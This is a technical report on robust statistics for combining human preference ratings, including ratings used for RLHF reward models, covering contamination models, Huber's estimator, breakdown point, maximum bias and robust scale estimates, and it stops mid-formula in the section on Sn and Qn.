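# Robust Aggregation of Human Preference Ratings with Outliers and Coordinated Raters

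## What a panel of ratings estimates, and how it goes wrong

Robust aggregation is the branch of statistics for combining several measurements of one thing when some of them may be worthless. When several people rate the same item, such as a hotel or an answer written by a language model, people usually combine their scores by taking the mean. This works well while every rater is honest and reasonably careful, but it can fail badly when a few are not, because each rating shifts the mean in proportion to its distance from it. Statisticians began developing alternatives in the 1960s, and rating websites and language model developers later faced the same problem.

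In this report, the location of a set of ratings is its centre, the single score that the panel is meant to provide. The scale is the typical spread of the honest ratings around that centre, except in "five-point scale", where the word has its everyday meaning.

### What raters supply, and who uses it

In some studies, raters give a score on a slider. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 participants talked with language models and scored 68,371 replies this way. Other studies use a short scale of fixed steps. The annotators for *IntelliAsk* (2026), a project that trains models to ask research questions, began with marks from 1 to 5, and after a quarter of the work over 85% of the marks were 1 or 5. A bell curve describes such data poorly, and when a panel is split between the two ends, its centre is a number that almost nobody gave. In a third format, raters see two answers side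 by side and choose the better one, sometimes also indicating how much better it is. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had five options, running from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better".

Developers of language models collect this material for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard procedure. Developers first fine-tune a model on good example answers. They then ask people to compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and from the choices they fit a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally they adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores, with a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point. The link between choices and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the hidden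 scores of two answers, then

P(a rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If A and B have equal scores, A has an even chance of being chosen, and if A's score is 2 higher, the chance is about 88%. Errors in the raters' choices carry over into the fitted scores. The language model is then trained using those scores, so these errors can lead to recurring mistakes in its behavior.

Reward models commonly learn the majority's choice, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They allow that human feedback may become less important as developers turn to rewards that a program can verify, but they expect it to stay central in safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

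Averaging several people's ratings reduces error. If each rater's error is independent and has standard deviation s, the mean of n ratings has a standard error of s/√n, so the mean of nine ratings is three times as precise as a single rating. This gain depends on the differences between raters being errors, and on those errors being independent.

### Noise, slips and blocs

Even honest raters judge the same material inconsistently. When ten participants in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study judged the same pairs again three days later, they preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues found one PRISM rater who had scored an identical exchange, "Hello" and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. That case was extreme, but inconsistency was common, with scores differing by 15 points or more in 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges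 that the same person had rated.

Averaging over a larger panel removes such noise only if the noise is centred on the right answer, and some evidence suggests it may not be. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful a prompt was from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent ones. Leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They leave open whether the filtered labels make a better reward model.

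Scattered outliers come from raters who go wrong independently and in different ways, such as by misclicking, no longer reading, or taking 0 for the best mark. Studies usually try to remove these raters before combining the ratings. *PlaylistEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge video, mixed in 10% trivial questions and discarded the ratings of anyone who failed one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped 151 of 972 judgments, some for failed checks and some because the answers were incomplete or the rater's behaviour looked abnormal. Screening may hardly matter in a carefully recruited panel. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) excluded one annotator, and adding that person's 14 reviews back to the other 933 moved the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%.

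A bloc is a group of raters who coordinate their scores, such as a seller's friends or a few annotators with a shared agenda. Attention checks don't catch them, because a member of a bloc can read every question with care. A bloc's errors all point the same way, which makes it more dangerous than the same number of careless raters. Research on rating systems has long distinguished between the two. In *Mitigating the Participation Bias by Balancing Extreme Ratings*, Guo, Kong and Liu (2025) sort earlier defences into those against individual spammers and those against raters who collude.

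Missing ratings can also bias the average. Suppose that half of all guests would give a hotel a 1 and half would give it a 2, but that only a quarter of the second group respond, while everyone in the first group does. The average of a very large sample will then be close to 1.2, although the true mean is 1.5. Discounting or removing unusual ratings cannot correct this, because every rating received is genuine. The problem matters less for a commissioned panel, where everyone assigned to an item is supposed to rate it.

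### The contamination model and the example panel

The standard description of a partly bad sample is

F = (1 − e)G + eH.

A panel's ratings come from a mixture, F = (1 − e)G + eH. G is the distribution of ratings from honest people with ordinary noise, and the panel is meant to estimate its centre. H is the distribution of all other ratings, and e, the contamination, is the share of ratings that come from H. The person combining the scores sees only the mixture. H is broad when the other ratings are scattered mistakes, and a spike when they come from a bloc that has agreed on one score.

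The model goes back to Huber, who used it in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964, reprinted 1992) to find estimators between the mean and the median. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits the paper with the first full mathematical account of what it means for a model to hold only approximately. The formula is useful because it assumes so little about H. Rousseeuw (2019), in the lectures *Robust Statistics*, gives the rule that one should not model the process that creates the outliers or assume that their share is known. However, the formula treats ratings as independent draws, and a bloc breaks that assumption because its members can all rate the same item.

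In an invented example, eight honest raters score an answer out of 100, giving it 62, 66, 68, 70, 71, 73, 75 and 79. The mean and median are both 70.5. Four more raters then join as a bloc, so e is one third. If all four give 20 (the far bloc), the mean falls to 53.7. If all four give 45 (the near bloc), it falls to 62.0. The median falls to 67 in both cases, because it depends on which side of it the bloc's ratings lie and not on how far away they are.

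A single mistaken rating has less effect. If the rater who meant 79 had read the slider backwards and entered 21, the mean of the eight ratings would be 63.3 and the median 69.

### Breakdown point and maximum bias

One measure of how much bad data an estimator can tolerate is its breakdown point, the smallest share of ratings that can move the estimate arbitrarily far when replaced with the most harmful values. Hampel introduced the idea in 1968, according to *Breakdown and groups*, a paper by Laurie Davies and Ursula Gather. In a panel of n ratings, replacing one is enough to move the mean arbitrarily far, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/n. Doing the same to the median takes (n + 1)/2 replacements, rounded down, so its breakdown point is 3/5 for five ratings and 6/12 for twelve. If adding a constant to every rating adds the same constant to the estimate, the estimator cannot have a higher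 breakdown point than the median. Once bad ratings are the majority, it is impossible to tell from the ratings alone which group is honest.

Maximum bias answers a finer question: how far can a given share of bad ratings move the estimate? Write T for the estimator. Its maximum bias at contamination e is the largest distance between T(F) and T(G) over every possible H. For the median with normally distributed honest ratings, Rousseeuw gives the formula

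maximum bias = Φ⁻¹(1 / (2 − 2e)),

in units of the honest standard deviation, where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the matching point on the normal curve. At e = 0.1 the result is 0.14, at one third it is 0.67, and as e approaches one half it grows without limit. The honest part of the example panel has a standard deviation of 5.3, so the formula predicts a shift of at most 3.6 points from a bloc of one third. The actual shift was 3.5. For any e, Rousseeuw adds, the median has the smallest maximum bias of all estimators that shift along with the data.

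The following figures come from letting the far bloc grow while the eight honest ratings stay as they are.

| Bloc members, all at 20 | Share of the panel | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| 1 | 11% | 64.9 | 70 |
| 4 | 33% | 53.7 | 67 |
| 7 | 47% | 46.9 | 62 |
| 8 | 50% | 45.3 | 41 |
| 9 | 53% | 43.8 | 20 |

The median gives way slowly and then all at once. Past the halfway mark it is worse than the mean.

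Unlike most measurements, slider ratings are bounded, here between 0 and 100. No estimate can go to infinity, so under a literal reading of the definition nothing ever breaks down, not even the mean. *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* recommends following the spirit of the definition instead, and mentions a 1992 version that allows for bounded quantities. Another proposal counts an estimate as broken once bad data push it to the end of its range, or to a value that no longer depends on the good data. The median in the last row of the table is broken in that sense, because it is 20 whatever the honest raters think. But the mean never breaks in that sense, because it still moves a little whenever an honest rater changes a rating, even though it is 27 points from where it should be. Davies and Gather, in *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and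 U. Gather*, raise much the same objection to the proposal, with the mean as their example.

Maximum bias is therefore the more useful of the two measures for ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, bad raters who make up a share e of the panel can move the mean by at most 100e points, and the exact limit depends on the honest raters' mean. In the example panel, a bloc of four moves the mean most by scoring 0, which lowers it 23.5 points to 47. If they all score 100 instead, it rises by only 9.8 points. When ratings are averaged, good items are easier to pull down than to push up. The median moves 3.5 points in either case.

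### Why small panels are hard

Panels for language models are often small. *PlaylistEval* used three annotators per pair, and *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* used three graders per item. On a panel of three, two raters who agree in advance control the median or the majority vote.

Bad raters can form a majority on a panel without coordinating. Suppose one rater in ten is bad and raters are assigned to items at random. About 2.8% of three-person panels will then have a bad majority, or 280 items in a dataset of 10,000. With five raters the figure is 0.9%, and with nine it is below 0.1%. These figures don't hold if a coordinated group can choose which items it rates.

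Having few ratings also makes it hard to estimate their spread, which an estimator needs to decide whether a rating is suspiciously far out. *Robust estimation in very small samples* (2002) studied samples of about three to eight measurements and concluded that location can be estimated robustly from three, but scale needs at least four. Some well-regarded methods also behave differently at this size. For example, the Hodges–Lehmann estimator, which takes the median of the averages of all pairs, equals the plain mean when there are four ratings.

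### Majority or average: a comparison from 2013

These questions arose for rating websites well before they arose for language models. In *Mathematical Modeling of Product Rating* (2013, in a version dated 2018), Xie and Lui compared averaging with a "majority rule", which reports the most common rating even if fewer than half the raters chose it. In their main example, 71% of honest raters give a product 2 out of 5, and the rest are spread across the other levels. They calculated that 77 ratings are enough to find the most common level with 80% probability, while the average needs 716 to come within half a point of its true value. They concluded that the majority rule is more reliable.

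The gap reflects the method of proof more than the two rules. Both figures come from a loose general inequality (a Chernoff bound), and far fewer ratings are enough. In the same example, three ratings identify the most common level with 80% probability, and Chebyshev's inequality, which uses the variance, guarantees that 14 are enough for the average. The two rules also estimate different quantities, since the average of these honest ratings is 2.17 and the most common rating is 2.

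The results on misbehaving raters have held up better. Raters who answer at random spread themselves evenly over the levels, so with enough ratings the most common honest rating still wins unless every rater answers at random. A bloc that votes for a single level wins once its votes outnumber the true level's lead over that level among honest raters, and collecting more ratings then makes the wrong answer more certain. In the example, this takes 37.5% of all raters if the bloc votes for 1, and 40.7% if it votes for 5.

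Xie and Lui then examined ratings of hotels on TripAdvisor, products on Amazon and sellers on eBay. By their criterion for the majority rule, only 12.8% of the hotels had enough ratings, compared with 74.1% of the sellers. Their check on real data treated each item's full set of ratings as the truth, so it only tested whether early ratings agreed with later ones. If a coordinated group had been active from the start, the check would have counted its ratings as honest opinion.

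Taking the most common rating also doesn't work on a slider. The eight honest raters in the example panel gave eight different scores, so when either bloc is present, its score (20 or 45) is the most common. Two colluding raters would have been enough to cause this. Grouping the same scores into five 20-point bands puts all eight honest ratings between 60 and 80, and that band wins by eight votes to four.

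## 1964: Huber's estimator of the centre

Peter Huber started from least squares. The mean of the ratings x₁, …, xₙ is the value T that minimises the sum of squared distances, Σ(xᵢ − T)². Carl Friedrich Gauss, who worked out the theory of least squares, knew that he had chosen squares mainly because they made computation easy, and Huber complained that later statisticians often forgot this. By 1960 John Tukey had drawn attention to how imprecise the mean becomes when data depart even slightly from the normal curve. Huber therefore asked whether minimising some other function of the distances would give a more robust estimate.

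An estimator of this kind is an M-estimator, where M stands for "maximum likelihood type". It is the value T that minimises

Σρ(xᵢ − T),

where the loss ρ is the penalty for a given distance. If the loss is the squared distance, T is the mean. If the loss is the plain distance, |xᵢ − T|, T is the median. To see why, suppose that more ratings lie above T than below it. Moving T up a little then shortens more distances than it lengthens, so the total falls, and it keeps falling until the two sides balance.

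At the minimum the total loss has a slope of zero. If ψ is the slope of ρ, then

Σψ(xᵢ − T) = 0.

This score function ψ gives the pull of each rating on the estimate, and the estimate is the value at which the upward and downward pulls cancel. For the mean, the pull is proportional to the rating's distance from the estimate, and for the median it is the same at every distance.

### The Huber loss

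Huber's choice lies between these two. Let s be the scale, and let u = (x − T)/s be a rating's distance from the estimate in units of scale. The tuning constant k sets the distance at which the loss changes from a parabola to a straight line:

- For |u| ≤ k, the loss is ρ(u) = u²/2, the score is ψ(u) = u, and the weight ψ(u)/u is 1.
- For |u| > k, the loss is ρ(u) = k|u| − k²/2, the score is k or −k, and the weight is k/|u|.

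Ratings within a distance k of the estimate influence it as they would in the mean. Beyond k, a rating's influence stays constant. The estimator becomes the mean when k is very large and approaches the median as k approaches zero.

In the example panel, the eight honest ratings have a median distance of 3.5 from their own median. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives their MAD, 5.19, which serves here as the scale. In practice nobody knows which ratings are honest, so the scale has to be estimated from the whole panel, which is a separate problem. With the usual constant, k = 1.345, the cap on each rating's pull is 1.345 × 5.19 = 6.98 points. The Huber estimate is then 66.004 for either bloc. The pulls at that value, in points, are as follows.

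| Ratings | Distance from 66.004 | Total pull after capping |
|---|---|---|
| 62, 66, 68, 70, 71 | −4.004, −0.004, 1.996, 3.996, 4.996 | +6.98 |
| 73, 75, 79 | 6.996, 8.996, 12.996 | 3 × 6.98 = +20.94 |
| Four bloc ratings | −46.004 (far) or −21.004 (near) | 4 × −6.98 = −27.92 |
| All twelve | | 0 |

Each member of the far bloc has a weight of 0.15 and each member of the near bloc a weight of 0.33. Pull is weight times distance, so the two blocs pull the estimate equally hard. Any bloc of four that agrees on a score of 59 or lower moves this panel's estimate to 66.0, so a fairly plausible score has the same effect as an extreme one.

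A procedure close to Winsorizing gives the same estimate. It takes every rating more than 6.98 points away from 66.004, moves it to exactly 6.98 points away on the same side, and then averages all twelve ratings. The bloc's ratings become 59.03, the top three become 72.98, and the average is again 66.004.

For either bloc, the estimate is much better than the mean, but it is still 4.5 points below the honest centre and a point worse than the median.

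### Computing the estimate by reweighting

The equation Σψ = 0 has no simple closed solution, because which ratings exceed the cap depends on the answer. The standard method is iteratively reweighted least squares:

1. Fix the scale s and the constant k, and choose a starting value for T, such as the median.
2. Compute u = (x − T)/s for every rating, and give the rating the weight 1 if |u| ≤ k and k/|u| otherwise.
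3. Replace T with the weighted average, Σwᵢxᵢ / Σwᵢ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until T stops changing.

When T stops changing, Σwᵢ(xᵢ − T) = 0. Each term of that sum is one rating's capped pull, so T solves Huber's equation.

On the far-bloc panel, iterating from the median, 67, gives 66.26, 66.07, 66.02 and then 66.01. Iterating from the mean, 53.7, gives 59.9, 63.4, 65.1, 65.7, 65.9 and 66.0. Even a start at 20, where the bloc's ratings are, reaches the same answer after passing through 30.9, 37.9 and 46.3. *A System of Subroutines For Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares Computations*, by Coleman, Holland and colleagues, describes early Fortran routines that let users start from either the fit that minimises absolute distances or the one that minimises squared distances. For a single panel of ratings, those starts are the median and the mean.

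The starting value makes no difference because the total loss is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards. With s fixed, write

R(T) = Σρ((xᵢ − T)/s).

The slope ψ never decreases as u increases, so ρ is convex. Each term of R is ρ applied to a linear function of T, so each term is convex, and so is their sum. Any point where the slope of R is zero is therefore an overall minimum, and an algorithm cannot get stuck at a low point while a lower one exists elsewhere.

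Reweighting also always moves T towards that minimum. Each rating's current weight defines a parabola that touches that rating's Huber loss at the current T and lies on or above it everywhere else. The sum of these parabolas therefore touches R at the current T and lies on or above it everywhere else. The weighted average minimises this sum, so moving T there lowers R unless T already minimises R.

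Although R is convex, its bottom can be flat, so it can have more than one minimiser. *M-estimates and robust location estimates* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, states that R curves upwards near any T with at least one rating within the cap, so a minimiser with such a rating is unique. In the example panel, 66 and several other ratings are within the cap of the estimate, so the answer is unique. If the far bloc grew to eight members, however, all sixteen ratings would be beyond the cap for every value between 27.0 and 55.0, with eight on each side, and all these values would minimise R equally well. The notes also give the loss √(c² + u²), which avoids such ties because it behaves much like Huber's but curves upwards everywhere.

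The proof above assumes that the scale stays fixed, but many programs let it change. For example, Pasquier (2026), in *Robust Regression*, lists a version that re-estimates the scale in every round, so the proof does not cover it.

### Why a parabola with straight sides

Many other losses also cap the pull of distant ratings. Huber preferred this one because of a minimax argument, in which the best estimator is the one whose worst case is least bad. He assumed that the honest ratings follow a normal distribution with a known scale, and that the contamination H is symmetric, so that bad ratings are as likely to be too high by a given amount as too low. The estimate then centres on the right value, and its only error is its variation from panel to panel.

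For large panels, the variance of an M-estimator is V/n. If the distribution of ratings F is centred on zero and the honest scale is 1,

V(ψ, F) = E[ψ(x)²] / (E[ψ′(x)])²,

where E is the average over F and ψ′ is the slope of ψ. For the mean, V is the variance of F, and sufficiently wide contamination can make it as large as one likes. Capping ψ at k prevents this. As Loh (2025) shows in *Short course on robust statistics*, contamination then does the most harm when all of it lies beyond the cap. There ψ² is at its largest, which raises the numerator, and ψ′ is zero, which lowers the denominator. The result is still finite.

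This explains why a cap helps, but not why ψ should be a straight line up to the cap. Huber settled that by finding the hardest distribution in the whole contaminated family, the one for which even the best estimator has the largest variance. Its density is

f₀(x) = (1 − e)/√(2π) × exp(−ρ(x)),

with ρ the Huber loss. Between −k and k this is the honest normal curve, scaled down to leave room for the contamination. Beyond k it falls off exponentially, which is slower than the normal curve does.

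For ratings drawn from f₀, minimising the Huber loss is the same as maximising the likelihood, and no other M-estimator has a smaller variance. Every other M-estimator therefore has a worst-case variance at least as large as the Huber estimator's variance at f₀. The Huber estimator's own variance is largest at f₀, because all the contamination in f₀ already lies beyond the cap, so no other M-estimator has a smaller worst-case variance. The shape of f₀ surprised Huber, who had expected the hardest distribution to have much heavier tails.

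The density must have a total area of 1, and this determines the best k for a given contamination e:

2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = e/(1 − e),

where φ is the height of the normal curve and Φ the area to the left of a point. For e = 0.05 the solution is k = 1.40, for 0.1 it is 1.14, and for 0.2 it is 0.86. More contamination calls for a tighter cap.

### The influence function and the constant 1.345

Huber's argument relies on special properties of the normal curve and on symmetry. Frank Hampel took a more general approach in his 1968 thesis and in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974). He treated an estimator T as a function of the whole distribution of ratings and took what amounts to its first derivative. Suppose that a tiny share t of the ratings moves to the single value x. The influence function is the resulting change in the estimate, per unit of t:

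IF(x) = limit, as t → 0, of [T((1 − t)F + tΔₓ) − T(F)] / t,

where Δₓ is a distribution with everything at x. For the mean this is x minus the mean, which has no upper limit. For an M-estimator it is ψ(x − T) divided by the average slope of ψ, so the graph of ψ already shows the influence of every possible rating, up to a constant factor.

The gross-error sensitivity is the largest absolute value of the influence function. For normal data, it is 1.25 scale units for the median, the smallest value for any M-estimator with a non-decreasing ψ, and 1.64 for Huber's estimator with k = 1.345. One per cent of very bad ratings, all on the same side, therefore moves the Huber estimate by roughly 0.016 scale units.

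Hampel looked for the M-estimator with the smallest variance on clean normal data among those whose gross-error sensitivity stays below a chosen limit. The answer is again Huber's ψ. The course notes *Optimally Bounding the GES (Hampel's Problem)* (2015) give a short proof. Multiplying ψ by a constant doesn't change the estimate, so we can fix its scale first. Minimising the variance then means keeping ψ as close as possible to a straight line, in average squared distance, without exceeding the limit. The closest such curve follows the line until it reaches the limit and stays flat from there.

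The notes also show how the two problems fit together. If A is an estimator's variance factor V on clean normal data and g its gross-error sensitivity, its largest variance factor under symmetric contamination is

A/(1 − e) + e g²/(1 − e)².

Huber's criterion adds a penalty for g, while Hampel puts an upper limit on g. At 10% contamination, the formula gives 1.94 for the median and 1.50 for Huber's estimator with k = 1.345. The best possible value is 1.49, at k = 1.14, so the exact choice of k matters little in this setting.

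The constant 1.345 was chosen to give Huber's estimator 95% efficiency on normal ratings without contamination, so 100 ratings give about the same precision as 95 ratings combined by the mean. SAS's *The ROBUSTREG Procedure*, the manual for a widely used statistics program, uses the same 95% target for most of its default constants and credits it to a 1977 paper by Holland and Welsch. By Huber's equation, 1.345 is the minimax choice when about 6% of ratings are contaminated, far below the one third in the example panel.

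| k | Efficiency on clean normal data | Estimate with far bloc | Estimate with near bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (median) | 64% | 67 | 67 |
| 0.64 (minimax for e = 1/3) | 83% | 66.9 | 66.9 |
| 1.345 | 95% | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| 2 | 99% | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| No cap (mean) | 100% | 53.7 | 62.0 |

Moving from the mean to k = 1.345 lowers efficiency by 5 percentage points and provides most of the protection against the far bloc. Moving on to the median lowers efficiency by another 31 percentage points and brings the estimate only one point closer to the honest centre. Klooster and Nielsen (2025), in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, object to the usual practice of tuning an estimator as if the data were clean and then citing its high breakdown point as a safeguard. Huber's estimator has the same breakdown point as the median, one half in large samples,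 but neither the breakdown point nor the 95% efficiency measures how far off the estimate will be when a fifth of the ratings are bad.

### Contamination on one side

A bloc of coordinated raters contaminates the ratings asymmetrically, so it shifts the estimate as well as making it less precise. The course notes on Hampel's problem call the practical limitations of assuming symmetric contamination obvious.

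The largest shift is easiest to derive for the median. Let the honest ratings be normal with centre 0 and scale 1, and put all the contamination far to the right. The median b must have half of all ratings to its left. Only honest ratings are there, and they make up a share 1 − e of the total, so

(1 − e)Φ(b) = 1/2, and therefore b = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − e))).

This is the maximum bias quoted earlier. A bloc on the left gives the same shift with the opposite sign.

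Loh also reproduces Huber's proof that no estimator that shifts along with the data can do better. The proof takes the part of the honest curve to the left of b, multiplied by 1 − e, and reflects it about b. The two halves together have an area of 1, and the new curve is nowhere lower than the reduced honest curve, so it is a possible contaminated distribution with the true centre at 0. Its mirror image, symmetric about −b, is another. The two curves have the same shape and lie 2b apart, so the estimator must give answers 2b apart. The true centre is 0 both times, so at least one answer is off by b or more.

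For Huber's estimator, the worst contamination again lies beyond the cap on one side, where each bad rating pulls with the full force k. The estimate shifts by an amount t at which the honest ratings pull back equally hard. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, state this as an equation, which for Huber's ψ becomes

E[ψ(Z + t)] = e k/(1 − e),

where Z is a standard normal variable. It has no closed solution, but it is easy to solve numerically. With k = 1.345, the maximum biases in units of the honest scale are these.

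| Contamination e | Median | Huber, k = 1.345 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| 0.4 | 0.97 | 1.25 |

At one-third contamination, the bias of 0.88 scale units is about 4.5 points in the example panel, which is the shift that the bloc of four caused. The biases also grow faster than the contamination. Multiplying the Huber estimator's gross-error sensitivity by the contamination fraction e predicts a bias of 0.16 at 10%, close to the true 0.18, but only 0.66 at 40%, about half the true value. Loh includes a rule of thumb from a textbook Hampel co-wrote that such straight-line predictions are quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and usable up to half of it. For these two estimators, those limits are about 12% and 25% contamination.

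Neither bias formula depends on the number of ratings, n. Adding raters reduces only the random error, so if the bloc keeps its share of the panel, the estimate converges to the wrong value. Klooster and Nielsen prove that neither the median nor Huber's estimator approaches the true centre when a fixed share of ratings lies above all the honest ones. In their simulations with 20% contamination, the Huber estimator's bias stayed at about 0.41 as the number of ratings rose from 25 to 400.

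This makes the usual error margins misleading. Fraiman and colleagues generated 10,000 normal samples for each of several sizes and contamination levels, with all the bad values 4 scale units from the centre. For each sample they computed Huber's estimate with k = 1.345 and a standard 95% confidence interval, which should contain the true centre 95% of the time. At 20% contamination, the interval contained the centre in 82% of samples of 20, 45% of samples of 50, 8% of samples of 100 and none of the samples of 200. Between samples of 20 and samples of 200, the average interval narrowed from 1.41 to 0.47 scale units while the bias stayed the same. Even at 5% contamination, coverage fell from 92% for samples of 20 to 82% for samples of 200.

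They then looked for M-estimators that give the shortest interval with guaranteed coverage under the worst one-sided contamination. The best ψ functions were almost indistinguishable from Huber's, but with constants k much smaller than 1.345. For 20% contamination and 95% coverage, the best k is 0.457 with 20 ratings and 0.176 with 500. It is smaller for the larger panel because random error matters less there and bias matters more, which favours an estimator close to the median. The interval extends 0.90 scale units either side of the estimate with 20 ratings and 0.44 with 500, compared with 0.09 for the ordinary mean of 500 clean ratings.

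## 1964 to 1993: estimating the spread of the ratings

Huber's estimator caps each rating's pull at k units of scale, so using it requires knowing the size of a unit. A distance of 7 points is suspicious if honest raters usually agree to within 3, and unremarkable if they usually differ by 15. A cap fixed in points would also affect the same opinions differently on a 0 to 10 slider than on a 0 to 100 slider. Every estimator that caps or rejects distant ratings therefore needs a scale. The median doesn't, because it depends only on the order of the ratings.

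The Huber estimates so far use a scale of 5.19, computed from the eight honest ratings alone. A scale computed from the whole panel must itself be robust, as Klooster and Nielsen point out, because otherwise outliers can still distort the location estimate.

### How outliers hide behind the standard deviation

The standard deviation, the obvious measure of spread, works poorly when some ratings are outliers. It squares each rating's distance from the mean, so outliers inflate it and then look ordinary when measured against it, an effect statisticians call masking.

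A common rule discards any rating more than three standard deviations from the mean. In the panel where a rater entered 21 instead of 79, the mistaken rating is 42 points from the mean. But the mistake raises the standard deviation from 5.3 to 17.5, so the rating is only 2.4 standard deviations away and the rule keeps it. A more extreme mistake would hardly increase that distance in standard deviations. In a panel of n ratings, no single rating can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean. For n = 10 the limit is 2.85, so the rule can never remove a rating from a panel of ten or fewer.

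A bloc is even harder to detect. With the far bloc, the standard deviation of the twelve ratings is 25.2, so Huber's cap at k = 1.345 is 33.9 points. The bloc is 33.7 points from the mean, just inside the cap. Every other rating is also inside it, so the Huber estimate is the mean, 53.7. With the near bloc, the cap is 17.8 points and no rating is more than 17 points from the mean, so the estimate is again the mean, 62.0. Even four scores of 0 would be only 1.344 standard deviations from the mean, still inside the cap.

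### The interquartile range and the MAD

The interquartile range (IQR) is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Multiplying it by 0.7413 makes it match the standard deviation for normal data. It leaves out the outer quarter of the ratings on each side, so its breakdown point is 25%, and a bloc of one third exceeds that. With the far bloc, the lower quartile of the example panel is 20 and the upper quartile is 72, which gives a scale of 38.5, compared with 5.2 for the honest ratings alone.

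The MAD tolerates more. Hampel promoted it in his 1974 paper on the influence curve, and its formula is

MAD = 1.4826 × median of |xᵢ − M|,

where M is the median of the ratings. Its breakdown point is 50%. On the example panel, the calculation goes as follows.

1. The median of all twelve ratings is halfway between 66 and 68, so M = 67.
2. The honest ratings are 5, 1, 1, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12 points from 67. The four bloc ratings are 47 points away in the far bloc and 22 in the near bloc.
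3. In order of size, the sixth and seventh distances are 6 and 8, so the median distance is 7.
4. The MAD is 1.4826 × 7 = 10.4, twice the 5.2 for the honest ratings alone.

The bloc doubles the MAD, mainly because the MAD is the distance from the median that covers half of the panel, or six ratings. The bloc is far from the median, so all six must come from the eight honest raters. The MAD therefore covers three quarters of the honest raters instead of half. The shift of the median from 70.5 to 67 increases the MAD a little more.

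With a scale of 10.38, Huber's cap is 1.345 × 10.38 = 13.96 points. Seven honest ratings, which add up to 485, are then within the cap. The rating of 79 is above it and the four bloc ratings are below it, so the equation is

485 − 7T + 13.96 − 4 × 13.96 = 0,

and T = 63.3. This is 7.2 points below the honest centre of 70.5, compared with 4.5 points when the honest scale was known and 3.5 points for the plain median. With the near bloc, it is only 1.3 points better than the mean.

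The same is true of large panels. When Klooster and Nielsen used the MAD instead of the true scale in their simulations with 20% contamination, the Huber estimate's bias at 400 ratings rose from 0.415 to 0.501 honest scale units. They also proved that collecting more ratings does not remove the overestimate. Solving their equation for a distant bloc that supplies one third of the ratings gives a MAD 2.09 times the true scale. This raises the Huber estimate's bias from 0.88 to 1.44 scale units, more than twice the median's 0.67.

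A smaller tuning constant compensates for the inflated scale. Huber's minimax choice for one-third contamination is k = 0.64, which gives an estimate of 66.1 from the same MAD. The usual 1.345 is a poor choice with the MAD when blocs of that size are expected.

### Solving for the scale

A scale can also be the solution of an equation, as location is for Huber's estimator. An M-estimator of scale, or M-scale, is the value s for which

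(1/n) Σρ((xᵢ − T)/s) = b,

where T is a centre such as the median and b is the average of ρ for standard normal data. If ρ(u) = u², then b = 1 and s is the ordinary standard deviation. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, give Huber's robust version, which replaces u² by the smaller of u² and a constant δ².

The breakdown point follows from the equation. Suppose a share e of the ratings moves off to infinity. Each of these ratings then counts as δ², so together they contribute eδ² to the average. If eδ² is less than b, the other ratings can make up the difference at some finite s. Once eδ² reaches b, no finite s is large enough. The estimate can also break down by falling to zero, which happens once a share 1 − b/δ² of the ratings sits exactly at the centre. The two limits are equal, at 50%, when b is half of δ², which happens at δ = 1.04.

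With that δ, the M-scale is 5.0 for the honest ratings and 11.7 with either bloc, slightly worse than the MAD. Ke and Avella Medina measure robustness by the smallest share of ratings that somebody must change to move an estimate by a chosen amount, which is more informative than the breakdown point. By their formula, with the centre of the honest panel held at 70.5, changing three of the eight ratings can double the M-scale, and making it infinite requires changing four. For a location estimate that relies on an estimated scale, they found only bounds, not an exact formula, because a changed rating affects both the distances and the unit used to measure them.

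Huber's 1964 paper dealt with this dependence by solving for location and scale together. His Proposal 2, which Bickel, in *On Some Robust Estimates of Location*, called Huber's principal estimate, consists of two equations:

Σψ((xᵢ − T)/s) = 0 and Σψ((xᵢ − T)/s)² = (n − 1)β.

Here ψ is Huber's capped score and β is the average of ψ² for standard normal data. Software still offers the method. NAG's *g07dbf (robust_1var_mestim)* can estimate location and scale together, and R Documentation's *Huber Proposal 2 Robust Estimator of Location and/or Scale* describes a function that starts at the median and uses k = 1.5 by default.

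Proposal 2 fails on the example panel. With k = 1.5, β is 0.778, so the squared scores of all twelve ratings must add up to 11 × 0.778 = 8.6. A rating at the cap has a squared score of 1.5² = 2.25, and four of these add up to 9, which is more than 8.6, so no solution can put the bloc beyond the cap. The scale grows until every rating is within the cap, reaching 28.6 for the far bloc and 15.0 for the near bloc, and the location is the plain mean in both cases. In large panels, the breakdown point is β/(β + k²), or 26% for k = 1.5, about half that of Huber's estimator with a fixed scale or the MAD.

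### Sn and Qn

In 1993 Peter Rousseeuw and Christophe Croux proposed two alternatives to the MAD. Both use the distances between pairs of ratings, so neither requires an estimate of the centre.

Sn = 1.1926 × medianᵢ (medianⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|)

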